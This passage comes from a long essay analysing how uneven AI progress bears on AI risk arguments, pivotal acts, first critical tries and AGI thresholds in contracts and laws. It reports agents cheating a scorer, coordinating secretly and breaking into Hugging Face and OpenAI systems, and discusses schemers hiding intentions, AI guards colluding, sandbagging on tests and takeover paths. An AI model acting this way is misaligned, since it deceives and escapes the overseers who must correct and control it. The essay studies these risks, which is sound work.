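If the thresholds are reached at different times, there is no single milestone to reach first. One country might be first to automate AI research while another is first to mass-produce robots, and neither ability would necessarily give that country a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Coming second in either race would then do a country much less harm than Aschenbrenner assumes.

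The more a country gains by finishing first rather than second, the more risk is worth taking to win. Suppose two rival countries are level, and one could cut corners on safety. This would raise its chance of finishing first from 50 to 70 per cent, but add a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which both countries lose everything. If the winner gets 100 points and the loser none, cutting corners raises the country's expected score from 50 to 0.9 × 70 = 63. If first place is worth 60 points and second place 40, cutting corners lowers the expected score from 50 to 48.6. With these invented risks, cutting corners raises the expected score only if first place is worth more than about 64 of the 100 points.

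Aschenbrenner can reply that only one ability has to arrive first, the ability to do AI research. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of the essay, he expects AI's abilities to be "spikey", with AI far better than people at coding and mathematics before it can do everything an AI researcher does. Once it can, he expects automated research to close the remaining gaps in perhaps less than a year. This is a good reply for abilities that depend on software, but a weaker one for military power, which also depends on factories and weapons. It also doesn't show that the lead would last. Aschenbrenner imagines a point in the intelligence explosion when China has just stolen the American model and is "right on our heels".

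A narrower argument still holds, because a country that falls far behind in automated AI research or hacking may be in danger for as long as the gap lasts. It therefore has reason to protect its models from theft and strengthen its defences. A lead can also give a country time for safety work. A section of Aschenbrenner's essay, highlighted in a reading list from Aalborg University, is called "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety". But using a six-month lead for testing means giving it up, and a government that thinks coming first decides everything won't be willing to do that.

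*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, also argues that the "Free World" should win the race to AGI, which it expects within a decade. But it accepts that the winner would still face existential risks. This is a large concession, because winning would then determine who has to deal with the danger but wouldn't remove it. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach notes that American policy, with its commercial deals and looser export controls, is quite unlike the security response Aschenbrenner expected. Governments may be making a mistake, but they aren't behaving as if getting there first were decisive.

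### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky's fullest list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone dates from 2022 and appears online as MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.) One part of it argues that whoever first builds an aligned AGI must use it for a "pivotal" act, which prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world:

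1. Two years after the leading project is able to destroy the world with AGI, about five others will be able to as well.
2. One of them eventually will, unless somebody stops them all.
3. An AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop them.†
4. While only one or a few projects have AGI, it is already powerful enough to stop the rest.†
5. So a careful project that gets there first must use its AGI to end the danger from the others.

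Yudkowsky's usual example of how an AGI could stop others from building a dangerous one is that it builds tiny machines to burn every GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. He doesn't recommend this, and chose it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the AGI would need to be.

Christiano replied two weeks later, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, that no single act has to be pivotal. Before any AI can overpower people, AI could advance alignment research or demonstrate the danger convincingly. It could also use up what he calls "free energy", the resources that a hostile AI might otherwise use to grow explosively, for example by fixing software flaws before such an AI finds them. He expects AI that can double the pace of AI research to greatly speed up alignment research too.

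He also objects to the decisive strategic advantage that many pivotal acts require. A company able to destroy everyone's chips could dictate a new world order, and states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Gradual progress may strengthen this objection, because governments would have more time to notice such a company and stop it.

Having abilities arrive at different times helps only if they arrive in a convenient order. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), by a LessWrong user called lc, argues that developers have some control over the order, because they spend billions on training AI for particular tasks and could train it to review transcripts or catch models that cheat. Oliver Habryka answers in the comments that the current order is bad. Skills are easiest to train when the results are easy to check, so AI has become much better at software engineering, which speeds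 up AI research, than at the conceptual work he thinks alignment needs. Another commenter points to published examples of automated safety research, but Habryka doesn't think they are the kind of work that aligning superintelligence requires. If he is right, uneven progress makes the problem worse.

Yudkowsky dismissed milder proposals, such as setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to improve public debate, because they wouldn't stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later. He is right that good research and good arguments don't stop anybody by themselves. Defences have to work against the most careless project as well as the average one, and this part of his argument still holds if progress is gradual. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests replacing "pivotal act" with "AI defense system", which leaves open what form the defence takes.

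Governments might also be able to halt AI development without the help of AGI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, call for an almost total ban on it. In the reassessment, lc considers a halt of more than two years well within governments' power, since building and running leading models takes the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people. A commenter objects that a halt would only delay the danger, as Yudkowsky wrote in his list, because weaker groups will eventually have enough computing power. That is true, but a long delay could be very valuable if researchers used it to learn how to align AI.

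### The single critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares's book divides the future into Before and After. Before, AI is not powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After, it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". Their argument is roughly this:

1. At some point an AI, or a group of AIs, will be able to take over if it tries.
2. If it does, nobody will be able to correct the mistake that led to it.
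3. Until then, developers can test their methods only on AIs that could not succeed.
4. AIs that could succeed will differ in many important ways from the ones developers tested.†
5. So methods that passed every test may fail the first time it matters.

Premise 4 has a dagger because of the word "many". In a sudden jump, AI would gain the ability to win, the ability to hide its intentions and new ways of thinking all at once. If these came separately, developers could study some of them in advance. But however gradual the approach, the later AI still differs by definition, because it has a real opportunity to take over.

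An online supplement to the book compares this to making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of your country. Even if he first behaved well as mock dictator of a town, you wouldn't know what he would do with an army, because the townspeople could still beat him up.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) uses the history of engineering to argue that continuous change doesn't remove the problem. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked slowly during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had flown earlier probes, but its tests on Earth hadn't reproduced eleven months of leakage in zero gravity.

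Smooth progress can lead to a sudden takeover attempt. In the comments on Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), one reader imagines an AI whose chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day. It will try only once it estimates the chance at 23 per cent, so it behaves perfectly for 22 days. A cautious company might trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points. The AI would then try on day 18, when its real chance was 18 per cent. The company would probably survive and learn something, but it would still need a way to stop the AI from trying when the odds were better. The company also wouldn't know the threshold beforehand, or whether the AI reasoned this way.

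### One try can succeed

Having only one try doesn't mean failure is likely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, points out that anyone who sips from a bottle of water gets one try at not drinking deadly poison. The moon landing worked the first time because engineers had learned enough from less dangerous work. Yudkowsky's examples include the fall of France in 1940, after which the French had no chance to extend the Maginot Line. A commenter replies that Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the claim that it is more than 98 per cent likely.

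Christiano agrees that there will be a critical try, but thinks researchers can learn a lot before it from experiments and failures. Yudkowsky says he never denied this, and his concern is whether they can learn enough. One of his defenders compares this to a painter who needs to cover the rent. The fact that paintings bring in money doesn't show whether the painter will sell enough of them.

Gradualists think people may well learn enough, because each new AI closely resembles the one before. lc argues that methods need to carry over only from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then to GPT-5.5, not all the way from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4.

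Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, makes the same point by extending Bob's career. Bob would be an intern, then a manager, then perhaps a real mayor and the ruler of a province, with a new version of Bob at each stage. For Bob to surprise everyone as dictator, every version would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak finds this very unlikely and expects misaligned AI to cause a series of growing failures first, although he concedes that people might have many chances and miss them all.

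### When schemers learn to hide

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes in the comments how Barak's series of failures might stop. He supposes that AIs above capability level H can reliably hide that they are scheming (pretending to share their developers' goals while pursuing their own), and that AIs can take over at level T. If T is below H, any schemer able to take over would still be bad at hiding, and so would its predecessors, so developers would have a good chance of catching one early. If H is well below T, a loyal AI and a scheming one look the same between the two levels. Developers can then study schemers only up to H, but their methods have to work up to T. Greenblatt calls this case relatively pessimistic but "not totally implausible". Barak doubts its assumption that the schemers would be allied, so that an early one would be willing to wait for a stronger successor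 to act.

Which level comes first is a question of fact, and we can't infer the answer from a smooth curve of general ability. In the reassessment, lc finds that four years of progress fit Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's, since AI has improved step by step even while companies use it heavily in AI research. That is good evidence about capability, but evidence about intentions is harder to interpret. One of Barak's co-authors on a study of scheming expects observed misbehaviour to fall to zero as models get better at recognising tests, which "will seem like progress". A falling failure rate could therefore mean that alignment is improving or that AI is approaching H.

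The number of chances to learn also depends on how fast AI progresses. Kokotajlo told Barak that he expects progress to be fairly continuous, but too fast for one AI to seize its developer's data centre, cause further trouble and get caught before another AI succeeds. If he expected several such incidents, he would agree that people had several opportunities to learn. Christiano may have moved towards Kokotajlo's view. According to a comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, Christiano now gives only a 40 per cent chance that takeoff will be slow by his own criterion.

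### Who guards against whom

Neighbouring systems might provide protection as well as evidence. Barak expects people with AI assistance to become better at defence as AI becomes more dangerous. A comment on *The Problem* similarly argues that far stronger AI will arrive in a very different world if AI roughly as good as people at research and computer security has already existed for several years.

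How well this works depends on what kind of takeover is possible. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of DSA that AI could have, each with its own first critical try:

| Who could take over | What would have to happen | Prospects for preventing the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| One AI alone | That AI tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI |
| Several AIs together | They all try, and can coordinate | Harder: rely less on AI guards and block coordination |
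| Several AIs separately, within a short time | They all seek power at about the same time, for instance during a war | Harder still, because they don't need to coordinate |
| Several AIs separately, over a long time | They all seek power over a longer period | Easier: people have time to correct one case before the next |

The brain-in-a-box story has only one AI, so only the top row applies. With gradual progress, the four kinds of danger could begin years apart, so the phrase "the critical try" becomes as ambiguous as "AGI".

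Relying on AIs to restrain one another can also make a joint takeover possible. If people need three powerful AIs to restrain a fourth, the four together may be able to take over. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent guards to make a deal with one another that excludes people. Whether they could do so under close monitoring is another open empirical question, and Carlsmith considers AI coordination a neglected area of research. To reduce the risk, he suggests relying partly on tools that don't act as agents and on technology that people can check for themselves.

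Surviving one critical try also means facing another, because somebody will probably build a stronger AI. Suppose each new generation has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing an irreversible takeover. The chance of surviving ten generations is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If the risk instead starts at 10 per cent and halves with each generation, the chance of survival is about 81 per cent, even over an unlimited number of generations. Smaller steps mean more generations, so gradual progress makes people safer only if the risk per step falls fast enough to offset the extra steps.

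## Arguments that gradual progress leaves time to respond

If AI improves in small steps, people can learn from each step before they take the next. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel gives three reasons to find this reassuring. Smooth progress makes events easier to predict, because next year's systems will resemble this year's. It lets researchers start on problems early, since they can already see roughly what they will have to make safe. It also exposes faults in weaker systems, which can do less damage. For example, a company that catches an AI lying about its work can look for the cause before it builds one that lies more convincingly.

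The computer scientist Andrew Ng illustrates the third reason with a family example in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. His two children once tried to mislead him during a game of hide-and-seek and were very bad at it. He writes that most abilities develop slowly, so if AI ever learns to deceive people on purpose, we will "see it coming from far away".

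In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will take decades to transform the economy and that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs in the meantime.

### Which failures come first

These arguments hold only if visible effects and small failures come before irreversible ones, and early enough for people to act. Gradual progress doesn't guarantee this. Suppose AI's mistakes first alarm the public in month 30, a legislature takes 24 months to pass a law, and AI becomes able to do irreversible harm in month 48. The law then passes in month 54, six months too late, even though every ability improved gradually. If the dangerous ability had improved faster, AI could have become able to do irreversible harm in month 24, before the public was alarmed.

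The reassuring order seems natural if AI's abilities rise together, because a weaker system is then weaker at everything, including causing harm and hiding it. This again assumes joint arrival. If abilities are uneven, a system can be poor at tasks where people notice its mistakes but excellent at one where a single mistake can't be undone. The children in Ng's example were inexperienced liars facing an adult who knew them well. An AI might become a good liar while it was still bad at office administration, and its overseers might be no better at catching lies than before.

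Some kinds of harm also give less warning than others. A slightly unreliable AI bookkeeper makes many small errors, and its employer finds some of them. But if a terrorist's AI-designed virus almost works, it harms nobody and may go unnoticed. Successful AI persuasion may also go unnoticed, because the people best placed to notice it are the ones who have been persuaded.

This objection weakens Garfinkel's second reason least. Even if abilities arrive in a bad order, researchers can study today's models, and what they learn may still apply. His first reason holds for each ability separately, but someone who can predict how every ability will progress still has to know which one matters. His third reason depends most on the order in which abilities arrive.

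Slow adoption protects people only from harms that require adoption, not from those a model causes before its developer releases it. In July 2026, for example, a model that no customer had used led an attack on another company. Kokotajlo similarly argues that the point of no return could come before growth speeds up.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone, but some found a way to communicate and set up a shared message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

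Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Many of the agents had received accidentally impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. Within four hours, they had a method that worked for every task (Greenblatt, 2026). But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they got their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

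OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could apparently have cheated without attacking anyone. Hugging Face investigated the intrusion and described it as an attempt to get the test answers. METR's account of the motive is better supported because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning. That reasoning shows that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, partly to help the other agents.

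As a warning shot, the case fits Garfinkel's argument rather well, because the small failures had so far come first and people could still repair the damage. The attack was larger and more alarming than earlier cheating on tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had already collected more than 100 cheating solutions from models, along with 24 incidents from public documents.

But they hadn't prevented the larger one. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. In September, independent researchers also found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a public German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI knew about this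 episode but hadn't disclosed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

The limited damage also doesn't show that people had the agents under control. A large share of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day, but agents then kept compromising OpenAI's own systems. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. These agents were trying to pass a test, and the tampering METR found was easy to spot and almost always aimed at the scorer. The case is therefore weak evidence about an AI that wants power and tries to hide that.

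People may also learn less from a later failure than from this one, even if it is larger, because investigators may not be able to understand the agents' reasoning. METR learned the motive from the reasoning the agents wrote down. At a Senate hearing in September, a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, how far AI was from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. He answered "Minus 12 months", since researchers had seen partly unintelligible reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before.

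### Four months of responses

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on 21 July. The table shows how long some of the responses took.

| Response | Days after disclosure | Did it bind OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| A House bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models | 2 | No, it was a proposal |
| OpenAI's announcement of new training controls | 28 | No, they were voluntary |
| Technical reports by OpenAI and METR | 36 | No |
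| Senate hearing on rogue AI agents | 71 | No |
| California's lawsuit | 118 | Only if a court grants the orders |

Awareness spread quickly. Two days after the disclosure, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on the House bill. Senators of both parties and a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI. Hobbhahn told the Senate hearing, "These are our warning shots" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Sam Altman declined an invitation to appear.

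OpenAI itself took the fastest practical steps. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's new security controls, which include more use of AI to monitor other AI, add an average of 20 per cent to the computing costs of some parts of training. A company that only wanted good publicity could have found something cheaper. But OpenAI said that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". If so, they are weaker evidence that people learn from warning shots, since OpenAI might have introduced some of them anyway.

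Disclosure improved mostly under pressure. After the wiki posts came to light, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and said that the AI community had no clear standard for this yet, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. In November, California alleged that OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, while Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the number it had disclosed publicly at 27. People outside a company can't learn from failures it doesn't disclose, and the record omits any that the company itself missed.

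California's complaint asks a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 per violation. Counting each of the 80 incidents as one violation would bring the fines to about $200,000 for each of the two defendants, less than experts think OpenAI spent on computing power just to investigate the attack. A court could count violations differently, but the orders would probably matter more than the fines. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

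Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found that it may be unclear under existing law who is liable when an AI agent hacks somebody on its own. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate hearing that criminal laws usually require proof of human intent. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, which doesn't depend on intent or carelessness, for agents that kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

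Some senators worried that acting would mean losing to China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, who wanted development to continue with stronger safeguards. Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which severely restricts the internet, would let rogue agents operate freely. His point is a good one for agents inside China's own economy, though Beijing might be more tolerant of research it considered important to its military. Either way, fear of losing the race can keep lawmakers from passing a law in response to a warning, even when nobody disputes it.

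By mid-November, the warning had changed one company's practices and put it in court, but had not led to new US rules for AI agents. Legislatures often take years, so four months is too short to call that a failure. But four months may also be a large part of the time available to respond, since the AI Futures Project forecasts that AI could replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

### Using AI to make AI safe

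Once AI can do AI research, the major AI companies plan to use it for safety research, and they hope the extra labour will make up for the shortage of time. Early systems would work out how to control and align the next generation, which would do the same for the generation after it. Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, had discussed this plan with Wiblin in October 2025. She is fairly optimistic about it because people have often used a technology to deal with problems it created. For example, cars made drive-by shootings possible, but police use cars too. She would also have the AI systems work on defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and on better ways for people to make collective decisions.

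The plan to use AI for safety research can succeed only if AI becomes good at that research before it becomes too dangerous to use for it, with enough time in between to do the work. If both happened at once, the plan would fail.

Cotra thinks the gap between AI that automates AI research and uncontrollably powerful superintelligence could be a year or less. Even that may overstate the time available to respond if, as Habryka argues, AI learns safety research more slowly than software engineering because the results are harder to check. When the agents at OpenAI were given a scored task, they spent days trying to fool the scorer. An AI with the same habit might produce safety research that looked excellent but was wrong.

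Cotra told 80,000 Hours that checking everything the AI did would slow the work down. If people stopped checking, they would be giving the AI the power to take over. She proposes using several methods of control and inspection until people have good grounds to rely on the results. That seems right as a goal, though people would have to develop those methods mostly before the critical period starts.

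The plan also depends on how much AI labour the companies actually redirect. None had made a numerical commitment when Cotra spoke to Wiblin. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a company's AI does the work of 10,000 researchers, held constant for simplicity, and another 9,500 researcher-years of capabilities work would make it too dangerous to control.

| Share of labour given to safety | Time until AI is too dangerous | Safety research done by then |
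|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 year | 500 researcher-years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 2,375 researcher-years |
| 50% | 1.9 years | 9,500 researcher-years |

Giving safety ten times the share of a company's labour produces nineteen times as much safety research, because moving researchers to safety also delays the point at which AI becomes dangerous. But a rival with the same resources that gives nothing to safety reaches that point in about eleven months. By then, a company that gives half its labour to safety has done only 4,750 researcher-years of safety work, and it still has to persuade the rival to use the results. A binding agreement on shares would therefore help much more than a promise by one company.

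Cotra wants companies to publish their best internal test scores every three months, and to report how much of their code AI both writes and reviews. These figures would help outsiders tell when the critical period was starting. Before then, she would focus on preparations that take a long time, since AI labour can't make up for a late start on them.

### Three orders of arrival

People preparing now also need to know what the world will look like when the critical period begins. In *The first type of transformative AI?* (Forethought, 2025), Forethought argues that the order in which AI transforms different parts of life is at least as useful to know as the date of AGI. It describes three possible paths:

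| Path | The world when AGI arrives | What to do now |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | Much like today's, with the same institutions | Get ready to automate safety research, and perhaps to slow development together |
| Turbocharged economy | Richer and faster-changing, possibly with mass unemployment and different groups in power | Write technical and legal rules for AI agents, and keep power balanced among people |
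| Epistemics first | AI already shapes how people find information and make decisions | Find ways to test which AI tools are trustworthy, and prepare for ambitious cooperation |

On the silent path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid improvement. Forethought thinks it would then make sense to leave many other problems to superintelligent AI, if people had made it safe. On the economic path, people would have years of experience with agents of roughly human ability before an intelligence explosion, so rules they write now could matter a great deal. Working on those rules for the next few years would help much less on the silent path.

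The third path could make the reassuring arguments stronger than they are today. If AI helped people see their situation clearly and cooperate, they might respond to a warning in weeks. But AI could also mislead people, and a population that trusted manipulative assistants would be worse at noticing warnings than one with no assistants.

Forethought doubts that it is wise to focus only on the silent path, because technology rarely advances in large jumps and Forethought considered the AI of late 2025 close to being able to power important changes. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI seems to have sped up research inside Anthropic while American productivity grew at an ordinary rate, as one would expect early on the silent path. But AI also drew public attention that year, as rogue agents came up in the Senate and in court. When the first automated AI researcher arrives, the economy may be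 unchanged and the public much more worried, which would not fit neatly into any of the three paths.

People may also be able to change the order in which AI abilities arrive. Forethought suggests speeding up technologies that help people coordinate or automate safety work, particularly those that contribute little to superintelligence. This is difficult when developers train one general model, because a model that improves a forecasting tool may also be better at hacking. It is easier to influence who uses an ability first, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos to companies that needed to secure their software.

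Forethought also argues that people today should favour work on the earliest transformations, because nobody else can work on those, whereas later ones will attract more people and a great deal of AI labour. This is a sensible way to divide research but suits legislation less well, since passing a law may take longer than the time between two transformations.

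## Thresholds in contracts, laws and company policies, and the milestones proposed instead

A contract or law that mentions AGI has to start or stop applying on a particular day, so its drafters need a more exact definition than a forecaster does. OpenAI and Microsoft tried for almost seven years to run a partnership under such a contract.

### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a condition of the deal under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI too loosely to determine when that had happened. In December 2024, the press reported a more concrete test from a 2023 agreement, under which OpenAI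 would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

Profit can be measured, but it is a poor guide to general intelligence. An excellent advertising system might earn $100 billion and be good at little else, while competition could keep a far more general system from making any profit. The test also referred to the ability to make the profits, so the companies could have argued over whether a system met it before any money came in.

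In October 2025 they changed who would decide. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The same deal made the verdict matter less, because Microsoft's licence would now run to 2032 and include models built after AGI. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms:

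| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | To 2032, exclusive until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
| Azure, Microsoft's cloud, as the only host for OpenAI's API | Until AGI | Ended, though products normally ship first on Azure |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue paid to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | To 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |

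Willison concludes that the clause is dead because the revenue payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". He is right about the payments and the exclusive rights. But Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, so it is unclear whether a verdict from the panel could still end Microsoft's access to research methods before 2030. The original penalty, losing the models themselves, had already been removed in October.

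Under the old terms, uneven progress would have made a lot of money depend on which definition of AGI was used. Suppose the revenue share were worth $5 billion a year, and AI met one reasonable definition three years before another. The choice of definition would then be worth $15 billion, with OpenAI gaining from the earlier date and Microsoft from the later one. Under those terms, Microsoft's lawyers would also have had to consider whether Greg Brockman was formally declaring AGI when he welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September 2026.

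Calendar dates solved this problem because the clause mainly divided money and rights between two companies that both wanted certainty. Dates are less suitable for a safety rule. Nobody knows what AI will be able to do in 2030, so a rule that started on a fixed date could come years too early or too late.

### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, contains a safety promise that also depends on AGI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter leaves the details to individual agreements but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

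Because the trigger is a forecast, OpenAI could act before the other project finished. This is a strength, since a promise to help after somebody else had built AGI would do little to prevent a reckless race. But OpenAI makes the forecast and also judges whether its rival is ahead and careful enough.

Jagged progress makes the last of these judgements especially hard. One company might lead in automated research while another led in robotics, and each could sincerely believe that it was closer to AGI. Sam Altman, who has forecast an in-house AGI by the end of 2026, is unlikely to expect a rival to get there first. Every company in the industry could therefore be bound by the promise without ever having to stop.

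OpenAI has also stopped emphasising the promise in its charter. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the promise as one way the company's structure gave it good incentives. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for the company's work and left out the promise. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of the commitment. That may be true in practice, but the charter on OpenAI's website still included the promise, and the company had not announced its withdrawal.

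Altman now expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This commitment doesn't depend on who is closest to AGI, so it suits uneven progress better. It is also much harder to break, because Altman doesn't specify which problems count as serious or who decides whether a solution is sufficient.

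### One trait or all of them

Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he cited the attack on Hugging Face. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later that month.

Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence covers far more than AI that is much smarter than people. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. Many people would call such a system AGI, and some would say it already exists. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing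 the US government.

The bill also bans AI with any one of six "precursor" characteristics, defined as traits that could lead to superintelligence. Two of them are the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping people design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

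An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, instead requires a system to have three abilities at once. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, equal people in most domains and potentially modify itself to escape human control.

A rule can take effect when AI has any one of several listed abilities, or only when it has all of them. If AI gains three listed abilities in 2025, 2027 and 2032, the first kind of rule applies from 2025 and the second from 2032. If AI gained all three within a few months, it would hardly matter which rule a legislature chose.

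A rule that applies to any AI with at least one of the listed abilities makes sense when each ability is dangerous by itself. An AI that helps terrorists build a virus is dangerous even if it is bad at office work. But each ability needs its own cutoff, or the rule will cover systems that nobody wanted to ban, such as a poker program that bluffs and so meets the criterion "deceive humans" when it is read literally.

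Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill as a whole would outlaw the leading companies' current models. The sponsors said in their press release that existing models could hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI." If that is true, those models already meet the bill's terms for a ban. Reason adds that people could face criminal charges for reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

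The bill's ban on precursor traits is separate from its temporary pause on advanced development, which would last until a new federal department had written safety rules. A company whose model could hack well would have to get rid of it, even if the company used it only to find and fix flaws in its own software. The sponsors might coherently answer that they want to stop companies early.

Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. This would avoid the poker problem, but the drafters would still have to say how much help from AI is too much. The existing bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. METR's estimate that AI caused most of a near-doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic could be used as evidence for or against the claim that AI already "greatly"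 accelerates research.

### Separate limits or a single score

Companies can set a different threshold for each kind of danger, with its own response. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, does this for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, which also requires them during development.

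This design works well for a system as uneven as Astra, because OpenAI could treat Astra's hacking ability as dangerous without first deciding whether Astra was AGI. But the company sets the thresholds and runs the tests itself, and a danger outside the listed categories may have no threshold. A model might also deliberately underperform when it detects that it is being tested.

In November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits of a different kind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. To measure capability, they suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text:

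perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually appeared at position i. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is easy to measure, and OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". But it puts models on a single scale, which works poorly when their abilities are uneven. Two models could predict ordinary text equally well even if one had months of extra training in hacking. A company could also stay within a perplexity limit by reporting the score of a version trained for conversation, since such training often makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

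A perplexity score would work better as a signal to run more detailed tests than as the limit itself. Altman and Brockman's condition for the first threshold, whether people can still monitor what the models do, is more relevant. They haven't said where that threshold lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Output without people

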